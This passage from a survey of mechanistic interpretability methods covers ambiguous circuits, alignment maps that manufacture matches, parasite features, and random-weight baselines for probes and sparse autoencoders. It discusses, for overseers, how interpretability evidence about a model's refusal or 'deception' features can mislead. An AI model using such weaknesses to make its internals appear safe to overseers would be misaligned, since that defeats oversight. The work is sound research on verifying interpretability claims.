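| Patching 12 random neurons flips the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 (median 4) | 1 to 8 (median 2) | 1 to 7 (median 2) |
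| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was therefore rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many cases the analyst could have published either of two explanations that shared no neurons.

Two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer need not be two separate mechanisms, though. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so an analyst can find two sets of five that don't overlap. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons' effects are the same in both cases, and only the margin differs. With additive effects, non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer can exist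 only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. Yavuz's combined effects were somewhat smaller than the sum of the individual effects, so this rule is only approximate for the real networks.

The results fit this arithmetic. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen and describes the comparison as exploratory.

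These neurons did depend on the content of the question, unlike those in the first study. Patching the same neurons on a different two-step question, with values from that question's own first step, typically lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question. But part of the effect was plain disruption, since copying in values from a two-step question that had nothing to do with Simba still typically lowered the margin by 85% to 92%.

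The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons largely for their individual effects, a method that could miss neurons that matter only in combination, and intervened only at the last word of the prompt. The non-overlapping subsets met the criterion on scores, but Yavuz did not check what the models would write. The recommendations that follow from the study are easy to adopt. Anyone who presents a group of neurons should also report what happens with values from other inputs, how small a subset is enough, and how large the original margin was.

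### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, wanted to know how many explanations a network can have when an analyst searches exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including

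(P OR Q) AND NOT (P AND Q)

(P AND NOT Q) OR (Q AND NOT P)

Both formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ. A mechanistic explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

The researchers ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

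A made-up neuron shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. An analyst who counts everything above 0.3 as "on" will label it an OR gate, but with a threshold of 0.7 the label changes to an AND gate. The analyst chooses the threshold, and such choices multiply from neuron to neuron, although the labels of later neurons have to agree with those of earlier ones.

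Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They still found 159 perfect matches under this stricter test, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that a network with more to compute allows fewer alternatives. These are toy networks with two inputs, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model has.

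#### Two circuits in GPT-2 with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, which has too many possible circuits to test them all. They searched for a set of connections that could do the name task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Random selection would give about 46 shared connections, so the overlap is greater than chance, but not by much.

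The researchers also found a path of three connections that produced the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from self-repair because they think the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation, before anything fails.

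Their tests show that each circuit can do the task alone, which is weaker evidence about what it does when the rest of the model is running. The three-connection path runs through one of the two heads that *Copy Suppression* identifies as suppressing names. A head that works against the output in the full model can evidently help produce the right name when the other components are switched off.

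### When a question has only one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a definition that makes such ambiguity easier to discuss. An interpretability task consists of three things that the analyst chooses:

- the queries, which are the questions about the network that an explanation has to answer, with a weight for each
- the admissible explanations, such as all circuits made of attention heads
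- the error measure D, which scores how far an explanation's answer is from the network's

The total error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = weighted average, over the queries q, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, not counting differences the analyst decided in advance to ignore.

In the example where Y = A OR B, there are four possible circuits. Each keeps the components it names and sets the rest to zero. If X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the circuits give the wrong output at these rates:

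| Circuit | Query: the normal output | Query: the output if someone sets A to 1 | Query: the output if someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An analyst who checks only the normal output cannot choose between three of the circuits. Also checking the outputs under the two interventions rules out all but the circuit with both components.

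If at least one admissible explanation answers every query correctly, using fewer queries cannot help the analyst narrow the explanations to one. An explanation that answers ten queries correctly also answers any nine of them correctly, so dropping a query cannot eliminate a perfect explanation and may let others pass. If no admissible explanation is perfect, dropping a query can leave exactly one that passes, but only because the analyst has made the test easier.

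An analyst can also make a task identifiable by allowing fewer explanations. For example, an analyst who considers only one algorithm will never find a rival. That restriction is an assumption, much like those Sims called "incredible" in economic models, and readers need to know about it. Adding queries is safer, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

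### Working with several explanations

Some purposes may not require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so. Reporting the whole equivalence class can also be more useful than reporting one member. An engineer who reads "either A or B is enough" can tell that removing A will not stop the behaviour, while one who reads "A does it" might expect that it will.

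Circuits that look different may also describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Although the circuits looked different, as if the models had separate machinery for rare words, connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

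In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for GPT-2's name circuit with thousands of combinations of published settings, including different types of ablation, and used a fixed rule to turn each result into a short statement for regulators. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. The circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.015), so they were not interchangeable. However, about a third of the circuits contained only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections and may simply have been incomplete. When Mahale held circuit size fixed and left it out of the statements, disagreement between statements fell to 27%.

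Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the search method, while Mahale changed the method. Different circuits found by one method may well be equivalent, but an analyst has to check this by testing each circuit on the inputs that produced the others.

Analysts can also choose between explanations by simplicity. This can rule out an explanation that adds parts without explaining anything more, but it cannot decide between A and B in the OR example, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. A preference for small circuits can also mislead, since it would reject "A and B", the only circuit that correctly predicts the interventions. Chen and colleagues' two large circuits present a similar problem in a real model, since it would be odd to reject one of them for having 131 more connections.

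Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks have the same interpretation without choosing an interpretation for either. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this principle, they make variants of a network by changing parts that its behaviour does not depend on, then check whether the network's internal activations resemble those of its variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means that the two networks cannot be told apart this way, and a score near 0 means that they nearly always can.

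Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the name task, scores averaged at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

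If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. But two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. For the name task, they made the variants by changing components that earlier researchers had left out of the circuit, so any mistake in that circuit would affect the comparison.

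## Check whether the mapping itself creates the match

Sun and Toneva's method doesn't require choosing an algorithm, but most researchers start with one and ask whether a network carries it out. They have to match the algorithm's steps to the network's activations, and often train a function to find the match. If that function is flexible enough, it can create the match by itself.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

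Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains it with a puzzle about two pairs of objects, which psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

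One algorithm for this puzzle has two inner variables:

L = 1 if the left pair matches, otherwise 0

R = 1 if the right pair matches, otherwise 0

answer = "yes" if L = R, otherwise "no"

To find out whether a network computes L, an analyst takes two puzzles, a base and a source, and works out what the algorithm would answer for the base if L had the value it has in the source.

| | Left pair | Right pair | L | R | Answer |
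|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | diamond, diamond | smile, frown | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source | diamond, square | smile, smile | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with L from the source | | | 0 | 0 | **yes** |

The analyst then uses activation patching to copy the part of the activations that is supposed to hold L from the source run into the base run. The network passes if it now answers "yes". The example is a demanding one because neither puzzle has the answer "yes", so copying the source's answer would not be enough. Repeating the test on many pairs gives

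interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps

The analyst still has to decide which part of the activations holds L. In a network that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the objects on the left. The two neurons are equal only when the objects match, so together they hold L. Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and analysts usually need an alignment map, a reversible function φ that describes a layer's activations h in new coordinates:

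z = φ(h)

The analyst swaps one coordinate of z, then applies the inverse map to return to ordinary activations. The simplest map leaves the neurons as they are. A rotation lets the variable lie along any direction, and a non-linear map can also bend and fold the space. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular method, leaves the network unchanged and trains a rotation until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

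Proponents value the method because it turns "the network implements this algorithm" into a claim that an experiment can refute. Some researchers had argued that puzzles like this one require symbols and that neural networks cannot solve them. Researchers then trained a network that could, and used DAS to show that the algorithm above fits it. They could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons, but they could match it after a rotation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) hold that at 100% accuracy the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behavior under the swaps tested, and that higher scores justify more confidence. They report scores of around 85% for an algorithm matched to the language model Alpaca, even on inputs unlike those used to train the map.

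DAS trains the map to raise the same score that later serves as evidence, so a high score may come from the network, the map or both.

### With an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm fits

In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an analyst who may use any reversible map can match any algorithm for a task to almost any network that solves it. Their theorem has five conditions:

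- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for a modern language model. They are enough because each input produces different activations, so the map can in effect contain a lookup table. One half of the table converts the activations to the value of the algorithm's inner variable. After the swap, the other half converts the new value to activations that happen to produce the required output. The score is perfect because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

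Sutter and colleagues then tested how much this happens in practice. They trained a small network on the two-pair puzzle, with lists of numbers as the objects. With rotations, the scores for the algorithm above fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that L and R are easiest to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed where L and R were easiest to find. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

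They also used the name task from the GPT-2 circuit, with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's inner variable recorded which of the two names the sentence repeats. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size while their weights were still random. The 410-million model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. A rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

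Two results count against the most pessimistic reading. One algorithm for the puzzle only copies the first object and leaves everything else to a single final step. Every kind of map scored around 50% on it, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, but the result means that a perfect match can exist without anyone being able to find it. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, the score was low, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names.

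If the network stores a variable in a non-linear way, rotations will miss it, but a map complex enough to find it may also find variables that the network doesn't have. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, because a powerful probe can learn the answer itself. They never agreed on a rule for how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations because the scores from rotations tracked the model's ability, but they admit that they cannot justify this preference formally.

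### The dispute over subspace illusions

Rotations leave no room for lookup tables, but an analyst can still use them to create an effect that the network does not normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three neurons. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron

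The output is always x. The first neuron follows the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. In the table, the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the analyst copies from the source | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
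| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction halfway between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | **5** |

The source's first neuron is 4 higher than the base's. A swap along the halfway direction splits this difference between the first and second neurons, adding 2 to each. This activates the dormant neuron and raises the output by 4. The direction's interchange intervention accuracy is as high as the third neuron's.

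Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. To do the name task, the model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for this information in the MLP block of layer 8 and in the running list of numbers after that layer. Earlier research had found that the MLP block contributes little. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on its output, so it can contain many disconnected directions.

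| What they swapped | Reduction in the gap between the two names' scores | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction that DAS found in the block | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| The direction that DAS found in the running list | 141% | 74.8% |

Swapping the whole block slightly helped the model give the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half the gap. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected part, which cannot affect anything by itself, was removed.

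Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. Their example is the third neuron in the small network, for which they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5 after the swap. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with directions of length 1, and rescaling the remaining direction to that length gives neuron values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. But the halfway direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so in this network the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the suspicious one.

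They argue more generally that "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues agree that this holds for the small network, where a rotation makes the halfway direction the causally active one. But they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Another possible explanation is that the block contains two real copies of the information whose effects cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that MLP blocks throughout a model would contain such exact pairs.

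Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% a failure to find anything. They trust interchange intervention accuracy more than the gap between the names, because the gap can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the gap because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three components that each removed half of the gap would together reliably change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this matches the network to an empty algorithm, "return the source's answer". They argue that researchers should fit maps to many examples and test them on others.

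The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, got 4% for the block and 70% for the running list, and also concluded that the block holds almost no information about the names' positions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Parasite features

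Disconnected directions are a special case of what *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls a parasite feature. A map creates a parasite feature by joining a direction that sorts the inputs to another that steers the outputs, even though the model does not use the first to control the second. Both directions may be in normal use.

Their clearest example is an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are", as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But suppose someone adds a neuron to such a model to record the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. An alignment map can still pick a direction halfway between this neuron and a direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the value along this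 halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man will then make the model produce "are". Real models don't need the extra neuron, because their activations already contain the subject's gender.

*Parasite Features* includes a proof that three conditions are enough for a linear map to achieve this:

1. Pushing the activations far enough along the steering direction, one way or the other, determines the output.
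2. The two kinds of input lie on opposite sides of a gap along the sorting direction.
3. The gap is wide compared with the spread within each group. A swap between groups can then move the activations past the steering threshold, while a swap within a group leaves them on the same side.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions work together. Suppose sentences about men lie between −1.1 and −0.9 on the sorting direction, and sentences about women between 0.9 and 1.1. On the steering direction all of them lie at −2, the model writes "is" below −1, and it writes "are" above 1. If the two directions are at right angles, a swap changes the steering position as follows:

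new position = old position + λ × (source's sorting value − base's sorting value)

The map sets the multiplier λ. With λ = 2, a swap from a typical woman sentence into a typical man sentence moves the activations from −2 to −2 + 2 × 2 = 2, and the verb becomes "are". A swap between two man sentences moves them by at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the verb stays "is". Any λ between about 1.7 and 5 would work. This happens even if the model has no connection between gender and verbs.

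A rotation cannot multiply the difference in this way, so it needs a wider gap between the groups, but the paper proves that rotations can find parasites too. Sutter and colleagues mostly used a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. This map made the invented rule appear to work on unseen sentences in Pythia-1B and two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap typically raised the odds of the verb required by the rule about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps raised the odds about 12-fold.

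#### Carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B

A parasite is more dangerous when the proposed algorithm, unlike the gender rule, is plausible and gives the right answers on ordinary prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes such an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has an inner variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81.

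Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right. The slightly more flexible map matches the carry variable to the model's activations, but rotations do not. To check whether the model uses the two matched dimensions, Sutter and colleagues removed them from layer 20. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the matched dimensions may matter very slightly more than random ones. But 45% of such sums need a carry when the digits are random, so a model that had lost its only carry variable should do far worse.

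As the researchers note, other components may have compensated for the removal, so this test is not conclusive on its own. In a second, stronger test, they trained the same kind of map so that changing the carry variable would add or subtract n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Each of these maps succeeded in at least 96.6% of swaps. Carrying a one never adds 7 to a sum. Because the same method can produce that result, its success with 10 is weak evidence about how the model adds. The model may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a non-linear form that these maps cannot capture.

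#### The diagnostic plot

The map changes only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot the result on a plane. They covered the plane with points, moved the activations of a randomly chosen prompt to each point, and coloured the point by how the output changed.

For ordinary grammar, where singular subjects take "is" and plural subjects take "are", prompts with plural subjects lie in the region of the plot where the model writes plural verbs, and prompts with singular subjects lie in the singular region, as one would hope. For the gender rule and the carry variable, both groups of prompts lie in a central region where the output does not change. The groups separate along one diagonal, while the output changes along the other.

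This also suggests an easier test. If both groups lie in the unchanging region, swapping both coordinates moves a prompt to the other group's position and should have no effect, even though swapping one of them works nearly every time. The same thing happened with the first two neurons of the three-neuron network and with the whole MLP block in GPT-2. An analyst can check for this pattern without drawing anything, using pairs of inputs that differ only in the proposed variable.

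The plot works for maps with two active coordinates but would be hard to draw for ten. Right angles between the sorting and steering directions are only one sign that they are unrelated, and the paper doesn't define exactly what "unrelated" means for a neural network. For the gender rule, part of the plot was certain in advance because every test sentence had a singular subject and so began in the singular region. The carry case is more informative, but the comparison still includes only two suspected parasites and one feature that everybody expects to be real.

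### Does triviality end the programme?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) similarly argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, implementing a computation is a trivial property that almost anything has. David Chalmers replied that an object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies to definitions that already include causal relations.

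They do not conclude that researchers should give up causal abstraction. They define implementation relative to a stated class of maps, and are even willing to accept the most permissive class, since a perfect match gives someone real control over the network, at least in principle. But they argue that a true claim of implementation is not always a good explanation. People want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they have not tried, or after more training. A child who solves the two-pair puzzle by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows instead of faces. A complicated map fitted to faces gives no reason to expect the same of a network, but a simple map based on how the network stores information might. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle new versions of a task.

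This works well for the 2025 experiments, where the map failed on new names. It works less well against parasites, which can generalise. *Parasite Features* also reports a map for Llama 3.1 8B that makes a review's sentiment depend on whether the review is about food or entertainment. The researchers trained it on words such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it on "concert", "breakfast" and new adjectives. On the new words, swapping the topics still made the intended sentiment about 37 times as likely relative to the other. The map relied on a real difference between topics and a real way to steer sentiment, and both extend to new words.

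The gender and sentiment rules fail the broader test Geiger and colleagues have in mind, because they wrongly predict what the model does with ordinary prompts. The carry algorithm passes because it predicts correct sums and the model produces them. For a plausible algorithm like this, an analyst has to check both whether the model needs the matched activations and whether changing them is enough to change the output.

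Researchers also disagree about how much they lose by restricting the maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. *Parasite Features* points to growing evidence of non-linear representations and predicts that researchers will need more expressive maps for harder tasks. If that is right, a low score with a rotation is poor evidence that the model lacks the variable.

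### Checks to demand

Suppose a developer reports that a model first judges whether a request is harmful and then refuses, and that this explanation has an interchange intervention accuracy of 95%. The mapping could have combined a direction that sorts requests by topic with one that steers refusal. The score would look the same as if the explanation were true, and so would the model's behaviour on most requests. An overseer can ask for five checks, each of which can miss different problems.

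| Check | Error it can catch | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the type of map in advance, and report the scores of simpler maps too | A map that does the algorithm's work, as with the untrained Pythia models | Rotations can miss non-linear variables and can still find parasites |
| Test on new content, such as new names or topics, as well as new combinations of the old | A map that has learned particular examples | Parasites can pass, as with food and entertainment |
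| Train the same type of map on an absurd rule | A type of map that can match almost anything | A failure with one absurd rule does not rule out others |
| Swap the whole subspace or component that contains the matched direction | An effect that appears only when part of the information moves | Two real copies that cancel out would look the same |
| Remove the matched subspace, and compare with removing random ones of the same size | A match that the model does not need | Backup components can make a variable look unnecessary when the model does use it |

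Testing the absurd rule is probably the most useful check for the effort, because it needs no new method and no theory of how the model stores information. For the refusal claim, the developer could train the same type of map to make harmfulness control whether the reply is in French. If that map also scores 95%, the original 95% is weak evidence about why the model refuses.

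## Compare learned features, stand-in models and verbal descriptions with baselines

Training a map on an absurd rule is one way to get a null baseline, the result of running the same analysis on a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. If the analysis produces an equally good explanation of that system, the explanation of the real model deserves little credit. Baselines matter most for methods that produce many explanations automatically, such as dictionaries of learned features.

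### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis without the usual correction for multiple comparisons found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. A scan measures many places, and at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in 20 places with no real effect passes by chance. Testing 1,000 such places would produce about 50 false positives.

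*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, repeats the exercise with the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 film-review sentences through it. Some of its internal measurements still correlated "significantly" with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

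Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove those correlations. The probe is a harder case, because a network with random weights still turns each word into its own list of numbers. The average of these lists over a sentence carries some information about which words the sentence contains, including words like "awful" and "wonderful". A probe can learn to predict sentiment from that, so a probe that beats chance doesn't show that the model learned anything about sentiment in training.

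The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained model with random models:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the whole method to the trained model and record the score.
3. Make B copies of the model with random weights and apply the whole method to each.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained model, and calculate

p = (1 + number of such copies) ÷ (B + 1)

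Twenty random copies are enough to get p below 0.05. If the trained model is no different from the random ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it comes first with a probability of 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random copy matches its score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 copies, p can go as low as 0.0099.

The researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, using 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

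The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, so training these layers added some geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

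An analyst has to choose the null to suit the claim.

| Null baseline | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The method finds this in any network of the same design |
| Random layers above trained word representations | The information was already in the words |
| Shuffled labels | The method can fit any labels |
| A partly trained version of the model | The explanation fits before the model can do the task |

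The last of these exposed the flexible alignment maps that matched an algorithm to Pythia before the model had learned the task.

### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose that an explanation is as likely to be true as false before anyone tests it. A true explanation passes a certain check 95% of the time, but the same method also passes 70% of the time on systems without the mechanism. Among 200 such explanations, 95 of the 100 true ones pass, and so do 70 of the 100 false ones. The probability that an explanation that passed is true is then

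95 ÷ (95 + 70) = 58%

If only 5% of the false explanations pass, the probability is 95 ÷ (95 + 5) = 95%. The true mechanism passes equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often false explanations pass.

| | Null passes 70% of the time | Null passes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after a pass | 58% | 95% |
| Probability after a failure | 14% | 5% |

A weak check is therefore much better at exposing a bad explanation than at supporting a good one. Passing it multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, so it takes about ten such passes to match one pass on the demanding check. Even that assumes the ten checks are independent, which is unlikely if they use the same model, prompts and dictionary of features. An overseer can't do this calculation if a report lists many passed checks without their null pass rates.

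### What sparse autoencoders impose

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as a sum of entries from a dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is the strength of that entry for the current word. Training makes the sum as accurate as possible while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. In a common version, it minimises

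reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the z values)

where a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer entries. The method assumes that the model represents many concepts as directions and uses only a few at a time. It will produce a sparse description whether or not this is true, because the training objective requires one. Nothing in the objective rewards entries that people can understand or that the model uses. People or language models name the entries afterwards, usually from the texts that activate them most.

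In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. A language model described each dictionary entry, then used the description to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones in other texts. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the difference was larger for the smallest models. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it appeared.

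In the later layers of trained models, an entry typically responded to a wider range of words than in random copies, where it mostly responded to one word or a few. A description like "responds to the word *bank*" is easy to write and confirm, so it gets a high score without revealing anything the model learned. The score measures how well a description fits an entry, so evidence of learned concepts requires a separate measure of how abstract the entries are.

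#### Recovering features that the researchers had planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (February 2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each activation. Some directions appeared often and others very rarely, as concepts seem to do in real models. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

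All four autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost nothing except the most common directions. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all appearances, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the data while missing nearly all the directions. Autoencoders could therefore miss a dangerous concept that a model rarely uses.

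Frequency isn't the only reason. When all directions were equally common, the same three kinds still reproduced about two thirds of the variation, but one of them recovered just 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The artificial features were independent, unlike concepts in language, but a method that fails with independent features would probably have more trouble with correlated ones.

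#### Random dictionaries for a real model

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at or near random values, and compared these baselines with fully trained versions on the usual measures. The best baseline scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the entries, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. A fact edit might make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

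These comparisons use three different baselines, none of which matches the trained version on everything. The table gives the results for one kind of autoencoder.

| | Variation reproduced | Detecting a concept | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary directions kept close to their random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
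| Random rule for when each entry is active | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concept detection result is the most damaging. A dictionary of random directions closes nearly all of the gap between guessing, which would score 0.50, and the trained dictionary. With 73,728 entries, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. Finding an entry that detects "deception" is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated a concept the model uses.

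The tie on editing facts is less impressive than it looks, because the random dictionary's score of 0.55 is poor. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B reproduced none of the variation and still scored 0.485.

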